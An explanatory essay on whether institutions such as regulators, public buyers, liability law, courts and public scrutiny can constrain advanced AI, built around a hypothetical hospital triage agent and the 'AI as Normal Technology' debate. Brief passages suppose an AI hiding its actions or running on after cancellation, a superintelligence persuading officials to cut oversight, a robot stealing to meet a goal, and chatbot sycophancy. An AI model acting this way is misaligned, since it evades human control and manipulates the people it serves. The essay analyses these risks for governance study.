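# Can Policy, Procurement, Liability, Courts and Public Scrutiny Constrain Advanced AI's Influence on Society?

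## What it means for institutions to constrain AI

Institutions constrain artificial intelligence (AI) when laws, public buyers, courts and public pressure affect where and how people use AI systems. This has become more important with general-purpose AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, which can perform many kinds of tasks in many settings. "Advanced AI" usually means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They add that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some practices into law.

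Researchers disagree about how much institutions can achieve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI changes society only as people and organisations adopt it, which leaves institutions room to shape it. Critics reply that law changes more slowly than technology (the "pacing problem"), that companies influence public institutions to serve their own interests ("capture"), or that sufficiently capable AI will evade institutions altogether. Much of this dispute depends on how people define the terms.

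### From capability to diffusion in one hospital

Emergency departments triage patients, which means sorting them by urgency. Nurses score each patient from 1 to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over several steps with little human direction. The agent would read each patient's record and the notes taken on arrival, then decide whom the doctors see first.

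Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. AI has shown a fair amount of capability in emergency medicine. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills* (Berthold, 2024) describes a study of 251,000 emergency visits in which an AI model judged priority as well as a physician did. *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (Semafor, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

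Neither result shows whether the hospital's own patients would fare better. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency departments and found an "area under the curve" of 0.874. That is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who goes on to deteriorate than to a random patient who does not; guessing would score 0.5. A high value does not show where to draw the line between urgent and less urgent patients, which matters a good deal. In the review's rough projection, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but would needlessly move 45 to 120 more patients up the queue. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that such scores do not establish that patients fare better or that a model is ready for clinical use.

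A product is a capability in a form that a hospital can buy, with a stated purpose, a price, instructions and a link to the hospital's records. A product that does well in tests can still fail in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly contained the answer.

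Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology for a task. In a hospital, several people make that decision, and they may disagree. Management signs a contract, and then a nurse at the front desk follows the ranking or ignores it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* argues that uptake depends on how nurses see the tool as well as on how well it performs, because nurses remain accountable for the final decision. Early results from real use look encouraging. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. But that tool advised nurses, and adopting the imagined agent would be different because it would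 decide in their place.

Diffusion is the wider process in which adoption spreads and work, rules and habits change with it. One hospital using a triage agent is an example of adoption. Diffusion would mean that most hospitals used one, nursing schools taught students to supervise it, and hospitals had reorganized their staffing around it.

### Who could refuse, alter or stop the agent

A gatekeeper is a person or body that must approve a use of AI. The obvious example in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Federal law exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. The software must not process medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's judgement rather than direct or replace it, and must let the professional check the basis of each recommendation.

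The FDA (2026), in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion. A clinician in a hurry has no time to review the software's reasoning, and urgency makes people rely more on automated suggestions, an error known as automation bias. The agency's list of regulated devices includes a stroke-triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. An agent that sets the order of the queue would very probably be regulated as a device too.

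European law reaches a similar result in a different way. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, lists uses that the law treats as high-risk, and it names emergency patient triage systems. High-risk systems are subject to duties including conformity assessment, risk management and registration, as RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains.

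Even with the regulator satisfied, the hospital's purchasing office could still refuse the tool. It could also agree on condition that it gets results broken down by patient group, a log of every ranking and a right to cancel. It would want to know whether the tool pays for itself and who made that calculation. For instance, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an economic evaluation across several American sites, and its authors' affiliations include the company Danaher Diagnostics alongside Yale and Johns Hopkins.

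The hospital's insurer could refuse to cover claims from automated triage, or cover them only if a nurse confirms each decision. A court could order the hospital to switch the agent off after a patient sues, but it is not normally a gatekeeper, because hospitals don't need a judge's permission to install software.

Newspapers and researchers cannot order other institutions to act, but they can inform them. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reported on an experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center with 221,556 tests of AI models. The researchers took real emergency records and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one of each pair later got worse. They then changed a single detail in the records. When that detail was a stigmatising label, the models moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. A purchasing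 office that reads such a story can ask the vendor whether its tool does the same.

### The five channels

These actors work through five institutional routes, or channels.

Policy means making and enforcing public rules. Legislatures and regulators set rules for those who build, sell or use AI. They act mostly before harm occurs, through licences, required tests and bans, and penalise violations afterwards. When a national law overrides state or local ones, lawyers call this preemption.

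Procurement here means the purchase of goods and services by public bodies, and the conditions they attach. A public buyer can constrain its suppliers through the contract before a system is used, and through inspection or cancellation while it is in use. Procurement binds only firms that want the sale. A private hospital's purchases don't count as procurement in this sense, even if its purchasing office asks the same questions as a public buyer.

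Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Injured people and their insurers bring claims against a developer, hospital or clinician after the harm, but the prospect of paying can change behaviour well before then. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

Courts decide disputes under the law. A judge acts on the parties to a case, which can include companies and government agencies, usually after someone alleges harm or illegality. Judges sometimes forbid a use of AI before any harm has happened.

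Public scrutiny covers the work of journalists, auditors, researchers, whistleblowers and protesters. They put pressure on the reputations of companies and agencies, before or after harm occurs, and often succeed only by prompting action through policy, procurement, liability or the courts.

Liability and courts overlap, but they are different constraints. If the agent ranks a man with chest pain too low and he dies in the waiting room, liability rules determine whether the hospital or the vendor owes his family money. Those rules can have an effect without a judge, as when an insurer raises a premium or a vendor settles. If the parties can't agree, a court applies the rules, and in some cases it may add punitive damages, which exceed the family's loss and are meant to punish or deter. A court can also act in ways unrelated to compensation, such as ordering the vendor to hand over internal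 documents, forbidding further use of the agent, or striking down the regulation that had kept the agent out.

Whether a channel operates before or after harm matters because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Channels that operate only after an injury have better evidence because someone has already been hurt.

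### Constraint as a difference

An institution constrains AI when it delays, alters or prevents a use that would otherwise have occurred. Suppose that, without intervention, the hospital would have switched on its agent in January. If a regulator's review pushes the start to October, the institution has delayed the use by nine months. If the agent starts in January but a nurse must confirm every ranking, or the vendor must first strip stigmatising labels from the record, the institution has altered the use. If the intervention leads the hospital to drop the plan for good, the institution has prevented the use.

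Prevention is the most complete of these grades, but not always the most valuable. A rule that makes nurses confirm each ranking might protect more patients than a delay or even a ban. Prevention can also replace one use of AI with a less visible one, as when the hospital refuses the agent and tired nurses start pasting notes into a chatbot on their phones. Calling something a constraint doesn't imply that it is beneficial. If the agent would have caught critical illnesses that nurses miss, patients will die because it was kept out.

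Nobody can observe what would have happened at the hospital without the rule, so the evidence has to come from comparing hospitals under a rule with similar hospitals outside it, comparing the same product before and after a lawsuit, or finding documents that show why someone changed a decision. Slow uptake alone proves little, because the hospital may turn the agent down for ordinary reasons, such as poor results in a trial, a high price, or the nurses' dislike of it. None of these counts as institutional constraint, unless an institution is behind the reason, as when the nurses dislike the agent because the law would hold them responsible for its mistakes.

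A rule on paper is weak evidence that an institution constrains AI. Validaitor, a vendor in the AI compliance market, gives 2 December 2027 as the date on which the EU's high-risk rules begin to apply to emergency triage. A European hospital that installs a triage agent in late 2026 will be using it for a purpose listed as high-risk, but the duties will not yet be in force. Validaitor also reports that hospital purchasing teams already ask vendors for evidence of how they have classified their products. If that is right, the law is affecting purchases before these duties apply, though a compliance vendor has an interest in saying so. In the United States, the FDA's guidance is non-binding, and any legal obligation comes from the underlying statute.

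Like a rule, a fine may not show that an institution has constrained AI. If a vendor earns $50 million a year from a triage agent, pays a $1 million penalty and keeps selling the agent unchanged, the penalty has not changed triage. The threat of damages is weaker still against a firm that is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay for the full harm it may cause. The news story about stigmatising labels constrains AI only if a hospital or vendor acts differently because of it.

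Observers can also underestimate how much institutions constrain AI, because the most effective constraints can be the hardest to find in the record. A vendor that expects ruinous lawsuits may never build an AI agent, and then there is no fine, court case or headline to count.

The same channels can also speed adoption. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Lawyers differ on how far the guidance goes. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review, while Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Liability can also encourage adoption. According to Semafor, the head of one medical AI company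 told reporters that it already borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to use the most advanced models for second opinions. If courts came to agree, a hospital would face legal risk for not using AI. Measuring how much a channel constrains AI therefore requires subtracting the uses it brought forward from the uses it held back.

### Limits on use and limits on development

Every limit described so far applies to a use of AI. The FDA regulates a "software function" according to what its maker intends it for, and Annex III lists systems by their intended use. The same underlying model might need a regulator's clearance to run the hospital's queue but little oversight to draft its discharge letters. If the regulator refuses clearance, the developer can still sell the model for other purposes or build a stronger one.

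A limit on development applies before a model is used. It might bar a company from training a model above a certain scale, or require safeguards before training begins, whatever the model is for. Such a limit affects every later use, including harmless ones. Limits on use can slow development indirectly, but only if they greatly reduce the sales that fund it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes both the benefits and the risks of AI mainly to deployment rather than development. If that is correct, limits on use cover most of what matters. The hard case is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own AI systems inside the company, before release or without it. This is still use, but no hospital board, public buyer or device regulator oversees it, and outsiders may not know it is happening.

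### What the question asks

"Can institutions constrain AI?" has no single answer, because it leaves open which influences, in which sectors, and up to what level of capability.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A triage agent that misranks patients is a malfunction, and among the easiest cases for institutions to handle, because it happens inside an identifiable organisation with managers and insurers. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages is harder to constrain because he doesn't seek anyone's approval. If nurses gradually lost their own skill at triage, a court would have little basis for a ruling, because the harm couldn't be tied to a specific person or date.

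Sectors differ just as much. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In many of them, a public authority or large organisation already stands between the technology and the person it affects. Private conversations with a chatbot and much freelance work have no such intermediary. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

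Capability is the least settled of the three, and test scores are a poor measure of it for this purpose. A better measure is whether a gatekeeper can still detect a use of AI, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop it. A hospital board can do all of this with a tool that advises a nurse. It could probably do the same with an agent that runs the queue, provided that someone keeps the logs and staff remember how to triage without it. If a system could hide what it was doing, or keep working after the hospital cancelled the contract, the board's refusal would no longer be enough to stop it.

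## The argument from slow adoption, premise by premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known version of the argument that institutions can shape AI in April 2025. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay states a worldview more than it defends a proposition, and it describes what they take to be the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it. They don't number their premises, but the part of the essay that concerns institutions comes down to this:

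1. AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than when companies develop it.
2. Deployment with serious consequences requires decisions by people and organisations.
3. Those decisions respond to rules, contracts, liability and reputation.
4. Adoption is slow enough for institutions to respond.

Conclusion: institutions can shape AI's influence without halting its development.

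The conclusion is only that institutions *can* constrain advanced AI's influence on society, so a country with weak regulators and indifferent courts would not refute it. But each premise has to hold for the uses of AI that matter most, and an average over all uses may hide the exceptions.

### Whether harm begins with deployment

The hospital example followed the essay's path from capability to product, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the eventual adaptation is "extreme personalization" of software. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a large advance in methods may take years to reach most people.

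The first premise is hard to deny, since a model that nobody uses can't misdiagnose a patient. In a later post in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". They say they stated it only because people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) reject it.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as deployment. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the main critique of the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. If the premise covers internal deployment, it remains true but is less reassuring, because outsiders have few ways to intervene in such deployment.

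Deployment can also produce harms that nobody planned for. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter cites AI companions and the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users (sycophancy), which has contributed to cases of so-called "AI psychosis". These surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised when the post appeared in September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that because prediction will often fail, institutions should invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and limit the damage. Their advice is sensible, but following it means accepting that institutions will sometimes act only after people have been hurt.

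### Decisions that no organisation makes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system each increase in responsibility only after it has performed well in a less critical role. For example, if a robot was told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

The AI Futures Project replies that this describes the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire specialists to connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor can open ChatGPT without any of this. The critique cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of its authors, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, finds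 that figure believable because he and a growing number of his colleagues type in treatment plans and ask the chatbot what they have missed. Another study it cites found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures suggest that much professional use began without a decision by any hospital or law firm, though they don't show how much weight the doctors and lawyers gave to the answers.

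The best evidence on this point comes from organisations with strong reasons to be careful. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the 27 organisations reported "shadow AI", meaning staff use of AI tools without their employer's approval, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of people did this. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

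Staff used these tools to draft reports, summarise regulations and write code. Some uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to public chatbots. At one organisation, software that monitors for leaks of sensitive data raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Most employees meant no harm. Slow official adoption was part of the reason they turned to unapproved tools. One interviewee complained that an organisation on a five-year planning cycle can't take advantage of a new technology, and others described staff who found their own tools while they waited for approved ones. When employers did supply an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, unapproved use fell but did not stop. Several leaders feared that strict blocking would push people onto their own phones, where the employer could not monitor what they did.

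The second premise concerns deployment with serious consequences, so this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no unapproved AI agents and no unapproved AI in safety-critical roles. Staff were chatting with the tools and deciding for themselves what to do with the answers. Leaders described their most sensitive systems as well protected, and the study recorded no major incident. The gatekeepers had lost control of who drafts documents with AI but had apparently kept control of what runs the water supply. This evidence comes from senior people describing their own organisations, and the researchers accept that it may miss what happens on the front line.

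Two details in the same interviews are more worrying than the chatbots. Some software suppliers had switched on AI features in products that the organisations had approved before those features existed, so the organisations became AI users without deciding to. Interviewees also said that some administrators, whose accounts have wide powers over company systems, could install whatever they liked without approval. An unapproved agent used by an administrator would be much more serious than an unapproved chatbot in the press office.

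Criminals don't seek anyone's approval before using AI, so the Knight First Amendment Institute essay turns to other defences against them. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people into revealing passwords. The essay therefore relies on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and in biology on controls over dangerous materials. These measures could limit the harm even if criminals had unrestricted access to AI, but they require institutions to prepare potential victims, which is a bigger task than rejecting a vendor's product.

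### What makes professionals hold back

The third premise is that decisions about AI respond to rules, contracts, liability and reputation. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) studied people whose organisations had already made AI available to them. The team interviewed 16 people in the United States who work in medicine, law, journalism, or public health and welfare, or who do research closely with people in those fields. They sorted the reasons for using or not using AI into four groups: the person's own background, their opinion of the AI, the consequences they might face, and the effects on others.

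Many of the feared consequences come from institutions. Interviewees mentioned lawsuits, the loss of a professional licence and damage to their credibility. One said judges may avoid AI tools because a bad decision could hurt them in a later election. Some vendors offer to cover a law firm's losses from chatbot errors, but the lawyer still answers to the client for the mistake. An interviewee in medicine, who noted how much clinicians pay for malpractice insurance, did not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away."

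Uncertainty about liability also deters people. Clinicians wonder whether the law would blame the developer, the hospital or the doctor, so clearer law could increase adoption even if it were strict. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites small drones as a precedent. US law on them was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly.

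Still, fear of consequences can't be the whole explanation. Interviewees said that lawyers use "e-discovery" tools to search and sort large collections of documents, despite serious penalties if a tool misses evidence or exposes a client's secrets, while doctors seldom use similar tools to review patient histories. If liability decided the matter, lawyers would hold back too. Yu and Talwalkar report that lawyers find these tools' errors comparatively easy to spot, and that faster work saves money for clients who pay by the hour. Doctors already have validated risk scores and doubt that AI would add much.

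The same study may help explain why so many doctors use ChatGPT while hospital AI tools go unused. Several interviewees preferred chatbots because chatbots let them ask follow-up questions, as they would with a colleague, while a conventional tool gives only a single recommendation.

Sixteen interviews can show that professionals consider liability and reputation, but not how often these change a decision. The Australian study contains a cleaner test of what changes decisions. Its 27 organisations disagreed about which other AI tools to block, but specific advice from the Australian government led all of them to block DeepSeek, a Chinese system, at least on company networks.

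In other cases, decision-makers responded late or hardly at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's main example of why high-stakes adoption should be slow is Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which missed two thirds of cases. But the title of the 2021 study that the essay cites for this failure describes the model as "widely implemented". Hospitals had adopted it before outsiders showed how poorly it worked. Epic later overhauled the algorithm, according to a 2022 report in the health publication STAT that the essay also cites. Scrutiny probably helped correct the tool but didn't keep it out of hospitals.

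Reputational damage was an even weaker constraint in an example from the AI Futures Project. In 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted violent sexual fantasies for several hours. Its owner briefly took it down before restoring it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. A hospital that behaved like this would lose patients and perhaps its licence. The third premise is much stronger where a profession or regulator oversees the decision than for consumer products.

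### Whether adoption is slow

For the fourth premise, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies mainly on *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors. The paper lists about 50 ways organisations use predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child, to make decisions about them. In most cases the organisations used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, which weights a few chosen factors and adds them up. They rarely used more complex machine learning, and the paper found no use of transformers, the design behind modern language models.

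The essay gives safety as a major reason for the delay. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate how it will fail, as the sepsis tool showed. Regulators such as the FDA often enforce this caution.

The AI Futures Project says this evidence is outdated. Predicting crime or illness from a few numbers was one of the few useful things AI could do in the 2010s, so people assumed that AI would enter society that way. Instead, doctors, programmers and government offices started using language models directly. Both claims can be true, since a court may still score defendants with an old formula while the lawyers in the case consult a chatbot.

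Slow adoption is also hard to use as a separate premise. If AI adoption in medicine is slow partly because the FDA slows it, then the slowness is a result of institutional constraint and cannot be an independent reason to expect constraint to work. A government that relaxed its rules because AI seemed to be spreading slowly might remove what was slowing it.

The essay uses electrification as an example in which regulation was not the main obstacle. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, it reports that the productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little at first from installing electric power. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Firms had to discover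 the right design by trial and error.

Some uses of AI resemble electrification. A hospital that let an agent run its emergency queue would have to reorganise its staff around the agent, and other hospitals would learn slowly from its mistakes. By contrast, a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion doesn't have to reorganise anything. The first kind of use would probably spread as slowly as electrification did, and the second as quickly as a phone app.

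### Breadth and intensity

Adoption figures support opposite conclusions because some measure how many people or firms use AI at all (breadth) and others measure how much they use it (intensity).

AI has spread fast, measured by how many people use it. Bengio and colleagues find that people have adopted it faster than they did the personal computer. Over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably under 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Programmers adopted it especially quickly. The AI Futures Project cites a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 62% already used AI to help write code and another 14% planned to start soon. It also reports that Cursor, an AI code editor, claimed a million daily users, and that Microsoft's chief executive said AI was writing 30% of the company's code. These numbers date from 2025 or earlier. *AI is Not Normal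 Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, adds that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had written about 90% of its own code.

Firms seem to be adopting AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, a rise of half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. The survey also measures how many firms use AI rather than how much they use it, so a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. It can also miss shadow AI, because the person who answers for the firm may not know about it.

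Adoption figures are lowest when they measure intensity of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate in effect assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it.

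Many workers can use AI even if it takes up only a small share of total working hours. Suppose that 40% of workers used AI and that everyone worked a 40-hour week. If AI accounted for 0.5% of all hours, the average user would spend about half an hour a week with it. At 3.5%, that rises to about three and a half hours. The data on hours is two years old, and intensity of use has very probably risen since.

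Intensity is the better guide to AI's effects on productivity and jobs, and to how hard it would be for an organisation to stop using it. But breadth gives a better idea of how many people are exposed to harms that don't require heavy use at work. An employee can leak a confidential document in one short session, and some harms to users don't depend on working hours.

The AI Futures Project goes further and argues that hours of use are a poor measure of a technology's importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed retail. The project's most striking example is the tariffs the Trump administration announced in 2025, which resembled what several chatbots recommended when people asked them how to calculate a tariff policy. If an official did take the formula from a chatbot, a few minutes of use affected world trade. The administration denies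 that an official did so, so the example shows only that brief use could have such an effect.

Critics also dispute the comparison with the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, so rapid uptake of chatbots is less impressive than it seems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and they spread in years rather than decades. It adds that surveys of adults leave out the AI that companies build into their own systems. For institutional control, the low price weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a free chatbot doesn't have to go through the purchasing office that an expensive machine does.

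None of these figures settles whether adoption is slow *enough*, because that also depends on how fast institutions move. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that safety regulation would be harder if adoption outpaced regulators, and they name the adoption rate of new applications as a key thing to watch. In April 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. If three quarters of doctors were by then consulting ChatGPT about treatment, that statement holds only if a consequential task is defined narrowly, for example as one where AI makes the decision itself.

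### Whether AI is too different for the comparison

Some critics accept most of the essay's claims about speed but reject its conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. Earlier technologies, including electricity, helped people act on their own ideas. AI can also take over the thinking, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to what happens once AI has spread.

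The critique illustrates the point with chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer alone. By around 2013, according to the critique, the human on such a team had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. According to the critique, this is true only by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team.

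This affects institutions because many rules depend on a human checking the machine. If the human can no longer add anything, the check becomes a formality. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predict that where a person must approve every AI decision, the person will usually end up approving them without real scrutiny, or the organisation will lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns, and limits on what each system can access. They also regard chess as unusual because speed matters so much in it. The critique responds that AI has also surpassed humans at predicting the structure of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle.

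Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. By "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable, and they suggest that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, though less effective. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so they were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model adopted their view. They say that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone abandon it. They also believe that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since many limits on its power lie outside the system and can't be removed by better technical design.

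The AI Futures Project disagrees most sharply here. It expects AI companies to build superintelligence and then use it to remove the outside limits, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor treat regulators and hospital boards as fixed obstacles, whereas their critics think a capable system could persuade them. Adoption statistics from 2024 or 2026 can't resolve this, because both sides expect the deciding evidence to come from systems more capable than those in use when the data was collected.

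Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect the thesis that AI adoption will be slow, but rapid adoption of capable agents could count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a given field. They accept that their claims about non-technical barriers would then face a much harder test. If agents reached that threshold in legal work, for example, the thesis would look strong if law firms still took a decade to reorganise, but a reorganisation within a year would count against it.

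The newsletter separates the economic argument, that better AI won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, from the safety argument, that people can control AI without first giving it human values. The two have little in common, so a reader could accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still doubt that anyone will keep control of the most capable systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. They also leave out military AI, so even if all four premises hold, their conclusion covers only civilian AI. That is a large limit for their critics, who count the military among the three adopters that matter most. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. An army that buys AI also decides how to use it, and secrecy keeps most outsiders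 from checking how it does.

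## Rules and licences that decide where AI may be used

Governments limit the use of AI in four main ways. They can require approval before a product goes on sale, as the FDA does for medical devices. They can grant a licence and later withdraw it, as California does for driverless cars. They can place duties on whoever uses a system, such as keeping logs or assigning a trained person to oversee it. They can also ban a use. Since February 2025, for example, EU law has forbidden employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

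Many of the rules that bind AI are older than the products they cover. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated whether or not a product contains AI, and that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards rather than lowering them to encourage adoption. Sometimes regulators add rules after an accident, as they did after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading is thought to have contributed, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers that pause trading. Aviation and finance regulators know who is using the technology and can usually tell when it has gone wrong, and policy works less well where regulators lack that information.

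### One device, from submission to hospital

Suppose a company builds software that reads brain scans and alerts a specialist when it finds signs of a stroke. The company first states the product's intended use: which patients, which scans, and what the doctor should do with the alert. Claiming that the software diagnoses strokes would probably require stronger evidence than claiming that it moves suspicious scans up the reading list.

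Medical devices can reach the market through three FDA routes. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 had taken the 510(k) route, 40 the De Novo route and 21 premarket approval.

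Similar stroke software is already on sale, so the company files a 510(k). In it, the company names the older product, called the predicate, and compares the purpose and technology of the two. It also includes test results, which typically show how well the software's readings of stored scans match those of specialists. FDA reviewers check that the file is complete, then examine the comparison, and can send the company questions. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for answers. If the reviewers agree that the product is substantially equivalent to the predicate, the FDA sends a clearance letter and the company can start selling.

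Hospitals can choose whether to buy the software, and those that do must decide whose phones receive its alerts. Once it is in use, the manufacturer has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety, unless the FDA agreed to them in advance. If the software proves faulty, the manufacturer usually recalls it, which can mean correcting it or withdrawing it.

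### What clearance shows about a device

The FDA authorised an average of fewer than two AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014, and 331 in 2025, according to *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026). About three quarters were for radiology, where the images were already digital.

It is less clear how well the process protects patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised up to early December 2025. They could link only 34 devices to a trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the 510(k) route does not require prospective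 testing, meaning tests on new patients as they arrive. A product can therefore reach hospitals because it resembles an earlier one, even if neither was tested this way. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that payers cover cleared devices whether or not patients benefit, so companies have little reason to run trials. They also accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove weak oversight, since the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see.

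Recalls give some idea of the problems that clearance misses. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one.

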